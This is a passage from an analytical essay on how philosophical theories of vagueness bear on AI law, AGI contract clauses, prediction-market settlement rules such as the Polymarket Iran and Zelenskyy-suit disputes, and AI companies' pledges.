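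The legal definition doesn't even sharpen the ordinary word well. If an AI derailed a train and 51 passengers broke their legs, few people would call it a catastrophe. The legislature has in effect introduced a new term, as an epistemicist would advise, but used a familiar word for it.

Lawmakers can have good reasons to draw an exact line even if there is no reason to put it at 50 deaths instead of 49. Companies need to know in advance what they must do, and officials need to treat similar companies alike. People who call an event a catastrophe seldom have to coordinate this way. If they are unsure whether 50 deaths make a catastrophe, they can report the number instead.

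Exact figures can also depend on vague events. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but a developer who only strongly suspects an incident may not know whether the 15 days have begun. New York's Act allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. This covers the suspicious developer better, but people can disagree about when the belief became reasonable.

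Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Act directs it to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before they train a model, and that outsiders can verify. The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", although that definition meets each of these criteria less well than the other three do.

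### Whether vagueness in law is useful

Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thinks legislators should leave some phrases vague rather than replace them all with numbers. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), he imagines a million organisers of outdoor parties on trial under an English statute against music likely to cause serious distress to local people. The first played deafening music, and each of the others played it imperceptibly more quietly than the one before. A court that convicts the first and acquits the last must at some point treat two nearly identical cases differently.

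A limit in decibels would have the same result. Endicott argues in "The Value of Vagueness" that a precise rule can be more arbitrary than a vague one. One of his examples is the English law against neglecting or abandoning a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. Legislators could instead set how many minutes a parent may leave a child of each age alone. Such a rule would punish some careful parents and spare some negligent ones, because the danger also depends on the child and the place.

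The phrase "materially contribute" supports his case. Suppose a legislature replaced it with "raise the probability of the harm by at least 20 percentage points". That rule would cover a model that raised the chance of 51 injuries from 70% to 90%, but not one that raised the chance of a million deaths from 1% to 15%. Companies would also argue about probabilities that nobody can measure well.

Roy Sorensen takes the opposite view in "Vagueness Has No Function in Law" (2001). Sorensen, an epistemicist, distinguishes cases that are unclear only relative to some method from cases that no inquiry could settle. It makes sense for legislators to leave the first kind to a court, which will have evidence they lacked. Leaving the second kind to a court doesn't help, because the judge can't find the answer either. She still has to give a verdict, and if she presents it as what the law already required,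 she is claiming to know something she can't. Sorensen thinks people credit vagueness with benefits that come from other features of language, such as generality.

The Binance case raises both kinds of question. Investigators with access to the records could determine whether the AI tool was essential. But there may be no discoverable answer to whether saving two weeks counts as material, and it is hard to see what a legislature gains by including the second question.

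Sorensen seems right that legislators don't want unanswerable cases for their own sake. But a drafter often can't have a flexible standard without them, so the point is weaker advice than it sounds. Endicott can accept that these cases are a drawback and still think the standard is worth having.

An unclear boundary may also be useful. A company that doesn't know exactly how much contribution is "material" has a reason to stay well away from the line, whereas a company that knows exactly where the line is may be tempted to stop just short of it. Sorensen could reply that a precise rule would have the same effect if companies couldn't easily tell which side of it they were on. The extra caution does little harm when it leads a company to report an incident that it didn't have to report, but it could do much more if it stopped the company from releasing a useful model.

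## Deciding what happens when the outcome is borderline

Even with a carefully drafted threshold, a case may arise that neither clearly meets it nor clearly fails it. People can leave such a case open in a discussion, but the parties to a bet or contract have to settle who gets paid. A settlement rule fixes what each side receives when the outcome is borderline, so that the parties don't have to work out what they agreed to after money is at stake.

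### Six settlement rules

Suppose two people bet on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. One buys a YES share, the other a NO share, and the winning share pays $1. If the best system at that point is a borderline case of AGI, they could settle the bet by any of these rules.

| Settlement rule | What a YES share pays in a borderline case | Theory that best supports it |
|---|---|---|
| YES only if clearly true | Nothing | Supervaluationism, for one-sided promises |
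| YES if true on some acceptable reading | $1 | Subvaluationism |
| Refund | Whatever the buyer paid | Supervaluationism, for bets |
| Payment by degree | The degree of truth, in dollars | Degree theories |
| Even split | 50 cents | Epistemicism |
| Judge or panel | $1 or nothing, as the judge decides | Contextualism |

Supervaluationism supports two of the rules because it treats a borderline statement as neither true nor false. If a company promises its staff a bonus when AGI arrives, it owes them nothing in a borderline case, since "AGI has arrived" isn't true. But if two people bet on whether AGI has arrived, neither side's claim is true in a borderline case, so a supervaluationist should prefer to call the bet off and return the money rather than pay the NO side.

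The subvaluationist's rule pays YES whenever AGI has arrived on at least one acceptable definition. This rule makes most sense when failing to pay is worse than paying too readily. Courts in many countries do something similar when they read an unclear insurance policy in the customer's favour.

An epistemicist thinks that one side has won the bet but nobody can find out which. If both sides are equally likely to have won, splitting the dollar evenly gives each side what its share is worth on average. But a system near the top of the borderline zone is more likely to have passed the hidden cutoff than one near the bottom, so an epistemicist could instead pay in proportion to that likelihood. In the simplified case based on the Remote Labor Index, if every cutoff from 30% to 80% is equally likely, a YES share on Claude Fable 5.2 would pay about 23 cents. A degree theorist would pay the same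 amount if the degree of truth rose in a straight line from 30% to 80%.

Contextualists expect the boundary to depend on what people are using the word for, so appointing a judge to set a standard for this particular bet makes sense. Supporters of the other theories can also accept a judge, as long as nobody claims that the judge has discovered where the boundary already was.

Somebody still has to decide whether a case is borderline, and the settlement rule affects how hard people will fight over that decision. If YES wins only when it is clearly true, moving a system from "clearly an AGI" to "borderline" costs the holder of a YES share the whole dollar. An even split reduces that loss to 50 cents but creates a second boundary to dispute, because moving from "borderline" to "clearly not an AGI" costs her the other 50 cents. With payment by degree, a small change in the facts changes the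 payment only slightly, so neither side gains much by disputing such a change. The parties do have to agree on a curve in advance, though, and the two curves for catastrophe described earlier would pay 10 cents and 57 cents for the same 1,000 deaths.

### One set of beliefs and six prices

Suppose a forecaster gives the best system at the end of 2030 a 0.3 chance of clearly being an AGI, a 0.5 chance of being borderline and a 0.2 chance of clearly not being one. The fair price of a YES share is its expected payout, ignoring fees, interest and risk aversion.

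| Settlement rule | Calculation | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| YES only if clearly true | 0.3 | $0.30 |
| YES if true on some acceptable reading | 0.3 + 0.5 | $0.80 |
| Refund | x = 0.3 + 0.5x | $0.60 |
| Payment by degree, if the average degree in the borderline zone is 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 | $0.50 |
| Even split | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 | $0.55 |
| A judge who would say YES in 70% of borderline cases | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 | $0.65 |

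If borderline cases are refunded, a buyer who pays x has a 0.3 chance of receiving $1, a 0.5 chance of getting x back, and a 0.2 chance of receiving nothing. The price is fair when x = 0.3 + 0.5x, which gives x = 0.6. This equals the chance that AGI has arrived given that the case is clear, 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), because the refund removes borderline cases from the bet.

The same beliefs therefore justify any price from 30 to 80 cents, a 50-cent range that matches the 0.5 chance of a borderline outcome. If careful drafting reduced that chance to 0.04, all six prices would be within 4 cents of each other and the choice of rule would hardly matter.

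A quoted probability of AGI means little to someone who doesn't know the settlement rule. If a market resolves YES only when AGI has clearly arrived, a price of 50 cents implies an even chance of clear AGI. If it resolves YES when AGI has arrived on at least one acceptable reading of the term, the same price could come from traders who expect no clear AGI but see an even chance of a borderline case.

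The prices of opposing contracts can also add up to less than $1. Suppose a separate contract pays $1 if AGI has clearly *not* arrived. The forecaster should pay 20 cents for it and 30 cents for the contract on a clear AGI. Neither contract pays if the outcome is borderline, so reading these prices as the chances of "no AGI" and "AGI" would leave 50% unaccounted for.

Refunding a bet is simple between two friends but awkward in a market where people resell their shares. Say Ben buys a YES share for 40 cents and Dan buys the matching NO share for 60 cents, so the market holds $1. Ben then sells his share to Carla for 70 cents. Refunding Carla's 70 cents and Dan's 60 cents would take $1.30, so the market would have to recover the 30 cents Ben made. An even split would give Carla and Dan 50 cents each, which the market's $1 covers.

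That may be one reason why Polymarket's system allows a split. According to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026), the system's ordinary final outcomes are YES, NO and "UNKNOWN/50–50". Another value means it is too early to answer, and leads to another attempt later instead of a payment.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For nearly seven years, the word "AGI" helped determine what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology. The terms changed several times, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public evidence for each version.

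In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison points out that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter. Suppose a system outperformed humans at about half of economically valuable work, or at nearly all of it but with some supervision. The charter requires high autonomy and better-than-human performance at "most" such work, but gives no way to decide whether Microsoft would have kept its rights in either case.

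In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a poor definition of AGI, because a company could in principle earn that much from many narrow tools, and an AGI that its makers gave away would earn nothing. It was more sensible as a contract term, because it preserved Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could pay its investors in full.

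The profit test made the borderline zone smaller but didn't remove it. The test depended on whether OpenAI's systems had the ability to earn $100 billion, and accountants could only have checked whether OpenAI had already earned it. If OpenAI had made $30 billion and its profits were growing fast, OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on every figure in the accounts and still disagreed about whether the systems were able to earn $100 billion.

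The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 added a requirement that a panel of independent experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until then, so the outcome in a borderline case depended on how strict the panel was. A panel that verified only clear cases would in effect have applied the rule "YES only if clearly true", to Microsoft's advantage. The panel could also act only after OpenAI made a declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest, whatever the panel did, which limited how much a disagreement could cost. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

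Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the test. Their amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

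Borderline cases of AGI no longer affect these terms, because the licence ends on a fixed date. The drawback is that the terms no longer depend on whether anyone has built AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 even if OpenAI builds an unmistakable AGI in 2028, and the licence then expires even if nobody ever builds one.

Vagueness may not have been the main reason for the change. The Decoder, citing The Information, attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their existing contract. But if the October terms had still applied four months after the change, when Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", the companies might have had to decide whether his remark counted as a declaration of AGI.

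### Paying out on an announcement

A bet on whether a company will *announce* AGI seems to avoid borderline outcomes, because anyone can look up what the company has said. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare lists two such markets. In one, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, YES wins if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the end of 2029, and the only source is OpenAI itself. Solflare has listed the chance of YES at 44%.

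Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* has much stricter rules. A company must "explicitly state" in an official announcement that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. More than twenty named sources, from Reuters to the company itself, can verify the announcement.

Brockman's remarks in September 2026 are a good test of both rules. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) attributed the phrase "AGI era" to OpenAI as a company, but the phrase fails the strict rule because it doesn't state that OpenAI has achieved anything. Brockman came closer when he said "I do think we're there", but he was giving a personal opinion. NO therefore seems the better answer under the strict rule.

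The one-line rule is harder to apply. At OpenAI's own briefing, its president said something that many listeners took to mean that the company had reached AGI. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as an announcement by OpenAI.

"Announces" is vague partly because a company can speak in many ways. A signed statement on the company's website is clearly a company announcement, and an engineer's remark to a friend clearly isn't. An engineer's public post, an executive's aside on a podcast and a slogan at a launch fall in between, and nobody can say exactly where announcements begin. How plain the statement has to be is also vague. "We have built AGI" satisfies even the strict rule. "We have basically built AGI" contains none of the phrases the rule excludes, but two careful judges could disagree about whether it is explicit.

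The strict rule works well in some other cases. For example, Jensen Huang's September post doesn't qualify, because he didn't say that Nvidia had achieved AGI.

Even a clear announcement may be false. If a startup covered by two of the listed news outlets announced that its mediocre chatbot was an AGI, the market would resolve YES. An announcement market is therefore a forecast of what companies will say, which depends on their reasons for speaking as well as on what they build. While the Microsoft clause was in force, OpenAI could gain or lose a great deal by declaring AGI. It can now declare AGI without affecting the rights tied to that clause, so its announcement would probably be weaker evidence of a change in its technology.

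### Whether US forces entered Iran

A large sum can depend on the meaning of an ordinary word. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Polymarket users traded about $269 million on whether US forces would "enter" Iran by 30 April. On 3 April, American special forces went into Iran to rescue a crew member from a fighter jet that had been shot down. Somebody proposed YES as the outcome, and *Amid US-Iran stalemate, $269 million question divides Polymarket* (The Week, 2026) reports that others disputed it twice before a vote confirmed it.

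The contract's full rules, which appear in Orrery's *US forces enter Iran by April 30?*, required US military personnel to enter Iran's land territory deliberately, for an operational purpose such as a military or humanitarian one. Special forces counted, but the rules excluded pilots who were shot down, intelligence officers, contractors and anyone who entered only Iran's waters or airspace. These rules support a different reading from that of Jan Czarnocki, a Swiss lawyer who had bet on NO. He said the contract was meant to measure the odds of "serious military intervention", with troops on the ground or extended operations by special forces, which is a natural way to understand the title.

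A rescue team easily meets these conditions, so this was hardly a borderline case under the written rules. It looked borderline to people who judged by the title or by what they thought the market was for. If the drafters had wanted to measure the chance of an invasion, they could have required, say, at least 500 troops to stay for a week.

Most of the money was probably on YES well before the vote confirmed it. On 5 April, with the outcome still in dispute, Fi, in *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission*, put YES at 99.9%. Fi is an automated commentator on a traders' forum and would be weak evidence alone, but Orrery's records also show YES rising by 46.5 percentage points in the final week and by only 0.2 in the final day. If traders had expected NO until the vote, YES would have jumped by almost 100 points at the end. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical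 Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, concludes that traders did expect NO, because the recorded price fell from 0.26 on 3 April to 0.002 on 8 April, just before the final YES, but those look like the prices of NO shares, which would fall as traders became more confident of YES.

Another market depended on whether the two countries would reach a "permanent" peace deal by a deadline in June. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes the dispute that followed an interim agreement. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, the rules excluded temporary agreements and those that "do not clearly establish a lasting end to hostilities". This wording is close to the rule "YES only if clearly true".

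Supporters of YES pointed to public statements describing the agreement as a permanent end to military operations. Opponents replied that negotiations were continuing and that parts of the deal, such as the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, would last only 60 days. The vote went to YES. The technology news site CTech quotes Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300 and objected that nobody had published a signed document by the deadline.

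His objection about the signature concerns the facts and what the rules required, and better drafting could have dealt with it. The disagreement about permanence is harder to resolve. If the agreement was a borderline case of a permanent peace, it did not clearly establish one, and NO should have won. But the voters may have thought it was a clear case. The word "clearly" meant that doubtful cases should resolve to NO, but people could still disagree about which cases were doubtful.

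### Putting the dispute to a vote

Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. CTech explains that voting lasts 48 to 72 hours and that a voter's power depends on how many tokens she has staked. Finance Magnates cites a Bloomberg report that nine wallets hold more than half of the tokens used in disputes. UMA's voters are therefore quite unlike the independent experts Microsoft and OpenAI had in mind.

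Voting works reasonably well for questions of fact, where voters can check the evidence, but it is less satisfying when the dispute is over what a word means. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a "suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, while others said it wasn't one without a tie or a matching set.

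People proposed and disputed both answers, and the vote went to NO. Traders complained that the interpretation was subjective and that a few people had too much control, though UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the result. A subjective answer was hard to avoid, because everybody had seen the clothes and more evidence wouldn't have helped. Splitting the payout evenly would have been easier to defend than either answer.

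A vote also means that traders in a borderline case have to predict what the voters will say, as with the judge who says YES 70% of the time. A trader who knows the voters' habits can make money without knowing anything more about clothes, wars or AI.

Polymarket sometimes clarifies a market's rules while the market is running. In a study of its settlement system, Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications that could be dated exactly. Of those that could be matched to a particular request for an answer, 83% came after the system had registered the request but before anyone had proposed an outcome. Clarifying a rule early is better than leaving it to a vote, but it can still hurt someone who bet on a different and equally reasonable reading. For example, if Polymarket clarified halfway through a market that "AGI" required skill at physical work, the price of YES would fall without any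 news about AI.

Two people who want to bet on AGI can avoid much of this by agreeing on a rule such as the following.

> Three named judges with no stake in the bet each classify the system as "clearly an AGI", "clearly not an AGI" or "borderline". If at least two choose "clearly an AGI", YES wins. If at least two choose "clearly not an AGI", NO wins. Otherwise each share pays 50 cents.

Judges may still disagree about which cases are borderline, but under the rule most of these disagreements end in an even split, so the judges don't have to agree on exactly where the borderline zone begins and ends.

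### Similar questions with different rules

Anyone who compares AGI forecasts from several markets should first check that the forecasts are about the same thing. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, studied more than 100,000 events on ten prediction markets from 2018 to 2025. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related event on another market.

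Gebele and Matthes's best example of a hidden difference between markets involves bets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often records a different temperature. Both the program they built to compare markets and the person who checked its work misclassified this pair. Careful readers can just as easily miss a difference between two definitions of AGI.

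Even when the rules were equivalent, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from the point where a trader could no longer profit from the difference. Gebele and Matthes say this is partly because a trader who exploits a gap has to tie up money on both markets until the outcome is final. A gap of a few points between two AGI markets is therefore no sign that their rules differ, but 20 or 30 points is a good reason to read the rules before concluding that the traders disagree about AI.

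The two Solflare markets, both with a deadline at the end of 2029, show how a small difference in wording can matter. A trader might buy NO in the market on OpenAI and YES in the market on any company. If the rules matched, at least one share would pay, because an announcement by OpenAI is also an announcement by a company. But the market on any company has stricter rules. If OpenAI announced an "AGI-level" system and no other company announced anything, the OpenAI market might settle as YES and the other as NO, and she would lose both bets.

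## Whether the choice of theory changes what anyone should do

For "AGI" and "catastrophe", the choice of theory almost never affects what anyone should do. People who have agreed on a settlement rule, for example, can resolve a borderline bet without deciding which theory of vagueness is correct. But the theories have different implications for some arguments, and for what people owe when they have made a promise with a vague condition.

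### Why the choice may not matter

Suppose a health minister is deciding whether to license an AI system that manages hospital admissions. She asks four advisers, each with a different theory of vagueness, whether the system is an AGI. They all give the same answer if it is a clear case, but none of them can give her an exact cutoff if it is borderline. All four would let her write her own threshold into the licence, and would tell her to choose it based on how it would affect patients.

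She may not need the word "AGI". She wants to know how often the system sends people to the wrong ward, and whether the nurses would notice. Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word lets us restate most disputes about AI risk as questions about particular abilities and harms. The new questions may also contain vague words, such as "serious" in "serious mistake", but they are usually much easier to investigate.

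Some drafting problems are ambiguities, which can be fixed without a theory of vagueness. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. One threshold depended on AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic explains that readers could take this to mean doubling the progress in AI's overall abilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and that it meant the first. The company could fix the phrase by saying which meaning it had intended.

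### Research and mistakes

Epistemicists think a borderline question has an answer, but on Williamson's version nobody can find it. Once the ordinary facts are known, his followers have no more reason to fund further research than supervaluationists do, who think there is nothing to find. Only an epistemicist who expects better data to reveal hidden cutoffs, as Kerr and Scharp do, has a reason to continue.

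A bigger danger is that people will stop too early on a question that only looks borderline, such as where a snake's tail begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicists stopped asking whether cold is the absence of heat, or heat the absence of cold, after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded that people should never give up an inquiry because the question seems indeterminate. That is too strict, since nobody has time to pursue every question. But supporters of all four theories can agree to look for a new kind of evidence before giving up.

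The theories differ more clearly over whether one of two people who disagree must be mistaken. Suppose a company announces that it has built an AGI, the system is a borderline case, and a shareholder sues over the announcement, claiming it was false. An epistemicist has to say that either the company or the shareholder is wrong about the system, but a supervaluationist or a degree theorist doesn't.

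These differences mostly don't matter in court. The shareholder has to prove that the announcement was false. If epistemicism is correct, she can't prove it, and if supervaluationism is correct, it wasn't false, so she loses either way. A judge who accepted a degree theory might consider partial damages but would need a curve that nobody could show to be the right one. A contextualist judge would ask which standard an investor would have understood the company to be using. That could change the verdict, but judges who hold other theories can ask the same question.

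### Reasoning by cases

A decision-maker can sometimes avoid a borderline question by arguing that AGI either is or isn't here, and that she should do the same thing in both cases. Anthropic made a choice of this kind in February 2026. Its policy at the time required it to make a detailed case about the risk of misaligned AI once a model passed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway.

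Anthropic's difficulty was partly a lack of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. A longer trial could have shown more about whether Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. But even after a perfect trial, people might have disagreed about whether the model could "fully" automate that job. Publishing the report made both problems less important.

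Epistemicists accept this kind of argument without reservation. Supervaluationists accept ordinary examples, such as the head teacher's argument about take-home essays, but have to be careful when an argument mentions what is true or definite, as this one does:

1. AGI is here or it is not.
2. If it is here, it is definitely here, so contracts needn't provide for borderline cases.
3. If it is not here, it is definitely not here, so contracts needn't provide for borderline cases.
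4. So contracts needn't provide for borderline cases.

The conclusion is plainly wrong. Supervaluationists who keep the rule for inferring "definitely A" from A have to forbid combining the two cases in this way. Epistemicists, who don't accept that rule, reject the second and third steps instead.

Under degree theories, even an ordinary argument can fail to show that its conclusion is wholly true. Suppose a company reasons that if AGI is here, it should hire more security staff to control it, and if AGI isn't here, it should hire them to prepare. If "AGI is here" is true to degree 0.5, then under the max rule "AGI is here or it is not" is also only half true. Under Łukasiewicz's rule for conditionals, both "if" statements can be wholly true even if "the company should hire more security staff" is true only to degree 0.5.

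If "AGI is here" is true to degree a, the argument guarantees only that the conclusion's degree of truth is at least the larger of a and 1 − a. Claude Fable 5.2 has a degree of 0.23 on the earlier straight line, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.77. The guarantee is weakest at 0.5, in the middle of the borderline zone, where people most need the argument. Edgington's rules remove this problem because they make "AGI is here or it is not" wholly true, so the conclusion is wholly true if both "if" statements are.

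Contextualists can accept reasoning by cases as long as the standard stays the same throughout. A manager might argue that if AGI is here, it can audit the company's accounts, so she needn't hire an auditor. If it isn't here, no AI is capable enough to have altered the accounts, so she still needn't hire one. The first step is plausible if "AGI" means a very reliable system, and the second if it means any system that can use accounting software. A system between those standards could alter the accounts but not audit them. Checking an argument for this kind of change in standard is useful whichever theory is correct.

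### Unknown conditions and indeterminate ones

People arguing about a borderline case can suspend judgment, but someone who has to act on it can't always wait. The philosopher Robert Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) shows that it can then matter whether she treats the answer as unknown or as indeterminate, meaning that the facts don't settle it.

He imagines a completely selfish man called Alpha, who is about to enter a machine that will alter him drastically. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment. If he pays $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. If he refuses, he can spend the money on a party before he goes in. Williams gives the outcomes these values for Alpha:

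| Choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine works by chance and Alpha has a 50% chance of surviving it, investing is worth 0 on average and refusing is worth −40, so he should invest. But if his survival is indeterminate, he has no 50% chance to use in the calculation, because he already knows everything that will happen to his body and mind.

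Williams considers a rule called Caprice, under which an action is permissible if it is best on at least one acceptable way of making the question exact. Investing is best if Omega counts as Alpha, and refusing is best if he doesn't, so Alpha may do either. He may therefore refuse and have the party, which would have been a mistake if it had merely been unknown whether he would survive as Omega.

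An epistemicist would treat the borderline case as unknown and average the outcomes. A degree theorist could do much the same, using degrees of truth as the weights. Williams thinks people who accept classical logic but reject epistemicism, as many supervaluationists do, should allow either choice.

Caprice still limits what Alpha can do over time. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Cancelling is best if Omega isn't Alpha, so it looks permissible too. But if he invests and then cancels, he ends up with +5 or −95, either of which is 5 worse than if he had refused at the start. Williams therefore requires later choices to fit earlier ones. In a version based on the work of the contextualist Stewart Shapiro, each action rules out the readings on which it would have been wrong, much as the remarks people accept in a conversation limit what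 they can say later.

Waiting causes a stranger problem, which Williams credits to the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit, to decide in five minutes. Accepting seems obviously right. But suppose Alpha knows he will then choose at random. If Omega is Alpha, waiting is worth 56 and investing now is worth 100. If Omega isn't Alpha, waiting is worth −94 and refusing now is worth −90. Waiting isn't best on either reading, so Caprice forbids it, which Williams agrees is the wrong result. Alpha could avoid this by choosing a whole plan, such as "wait, then invest", which is worth 101 if Omega is Alpha. Nobody can plan for every possibility, as Williams points out, but an organisation can at least decide in advance what it will do if a condition is still borderline at its deadline.

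### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledges that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The condition is vague, but the charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that the company's new principles of April 2026 drop the idea of stepping aside, though the clause was still in the charter in June.

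The typical trigger makes "close" more precise but still depends on what counts as AGI. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters give a rival a 35% chance of building a clear AGI within two years, a 40% chance of building only a borderline one, and a 25% chance of neither. The rival's chance of success is then 35% on the strictest acceptable definition and 75% on the most lenient, so a supervaluationist will say it is indeterminate whether the chance is better than even. An epistemicist who thinks a borderline system has an even chance of being past the hidden cutoff will add half of the 40% to the 35%, get 55%, and conclude that the rival has met the condition.

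Other words in the clause can have borderline cases too. Suppose a rival is clearly close to AGI but only borderline "safety-conscious", because it tests its models thoroughly and then releases them in a hurry. Suppose also that, apart from the pledge, OpenAI values competing at 40 more than assisting, and that breaking the pledge would lower the value of competing by 100. OpenAI could also compromise by sharing its safety research while still competing. Apart from the pledge, it values this at 25 more than assisting, but if the pledge applies, the value falls by 30 because OpenAI would be keeping the pledge only in part.

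| Choice | If the rival is safety-conscious | If it is not | Average, if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | −5 | +25 | +10 |
| Compete | −60 | +40 | −10 |

If OpenAI treats the condition as unknown, with each answer equally likely, it should compromise. If it treats the condition as indeterminate and follows Caprice, it may either assist or compete. Caprice rules out compromising because that isn't the best option on either reading.

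That seems too strict for a promise. A company that partly keeps a doubtful pledge behaves better than one that ignores it, so a rule that permits only ignoring it is odd. Williams warns against assuming that what is right for indeterminate survival is right for all indeterminacy. In a later survey, *Indeterminate Oughts*, he wrote that it was too early to say which approach to moral decisions under indeterminacy would prove right.

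Caprice also gives the party that made the promise a lot of freedom. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company with that opinion would probably choose whichever reading let it keep competing. Having to be consistent would restrain it a little. If OpenAI refused to help a rival, saying the rival wasn't safety-conscious, it couldn't then praise that rival as safety-conscious when the two lobbied together against a new law.

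The theory of vagueness affects only part of this decision. Alpha cares directly about whether Omega is Alpha, whereas OpenAI should care mainly about what the rival's system could do and how the rival would control it. Whether the rival counts as "safety-conscious" doesn't change those facts. It affects only whether OpenAI would be breaking its promise.

A company can avoid even that dependence by writing the pledge differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay development, if necessary, when the company is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the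 pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include such automation. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The pledge depends on what Anthropic itself concludes, so a model that its staff can't classify doesn't trigger it. Supporters of all four theories can agree on that. But because the company judges its own case, outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken the pledge. The threshold doesn't yet seem close in one respect, since Anthropic says its model Mythos 5.1 remains well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers.

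### Matching theories to approaches in AI policy

If theories of vagueness made a large practical difference, one might expect them to underlie different approaches to AI policy. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that they do. They focus on vagueness about whether an AI system is safe, and match three theories with three approaches.

They match epistemicism with efforts to have AI systems learn human preferences by observing what people do, since both assume that a right answer exists. Their second theory, ontic incomparabilism, holds that the world itself doesn't favour one way of drawing boundaries over others. They match it with the belief that human values are too varied for any single scheme, and with refusing some technologies, such as facial recognition. The third, semantic indeterminism, holds that a concept is only as definite as a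 community's agreement about it. They match it with work on AI fairness, which researchers have defined in many competing ways.

The first match is weak. Dobbe and colleagues say that, for an epistemicist, more information may help reveal a boundary, but Williamson holds that nobody can discover the cutoff of a vague word. An engineer also doesn't need to believe in hidden cutoffs to train a system on people's choices. She could be a supervaluationist and train it to avoid anything unsafe on at least one acceptable definition.

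Dobbe and colleagues also suggest that, for epistemicists, one of any two options must be better than the other or the two must be equally good. This doesn't follow. An epistemicist thinks that "A is better than B", "B is better than A" and "A and B are equally good" are each either true or false, but all three might be false.

The second match rests on a confusion between having many values and having vague ones. Someone could think privacy and safety are different values, each with an exact boundary. People can also refuse facial recognition because they think it is clearly harmful, without any opinion about whether the world is vague.

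The third match is the closest, because competing definitions of "fair" resemble competing precisifications. But in Dobbe and colleagues' example, Persians and Romans each confidently draw their own line for "heap", which is a difference in meaning between communities, not a borderline case within one. The category also includes fuzzy logic, a degree theory, and would presumably have to include supervaluationism, which Dobbe and colleagues don't discuss. Those two theories differ on reasoning by cases and on Alpha's investment, so grouping them hides some of the differences that matter most in practice.

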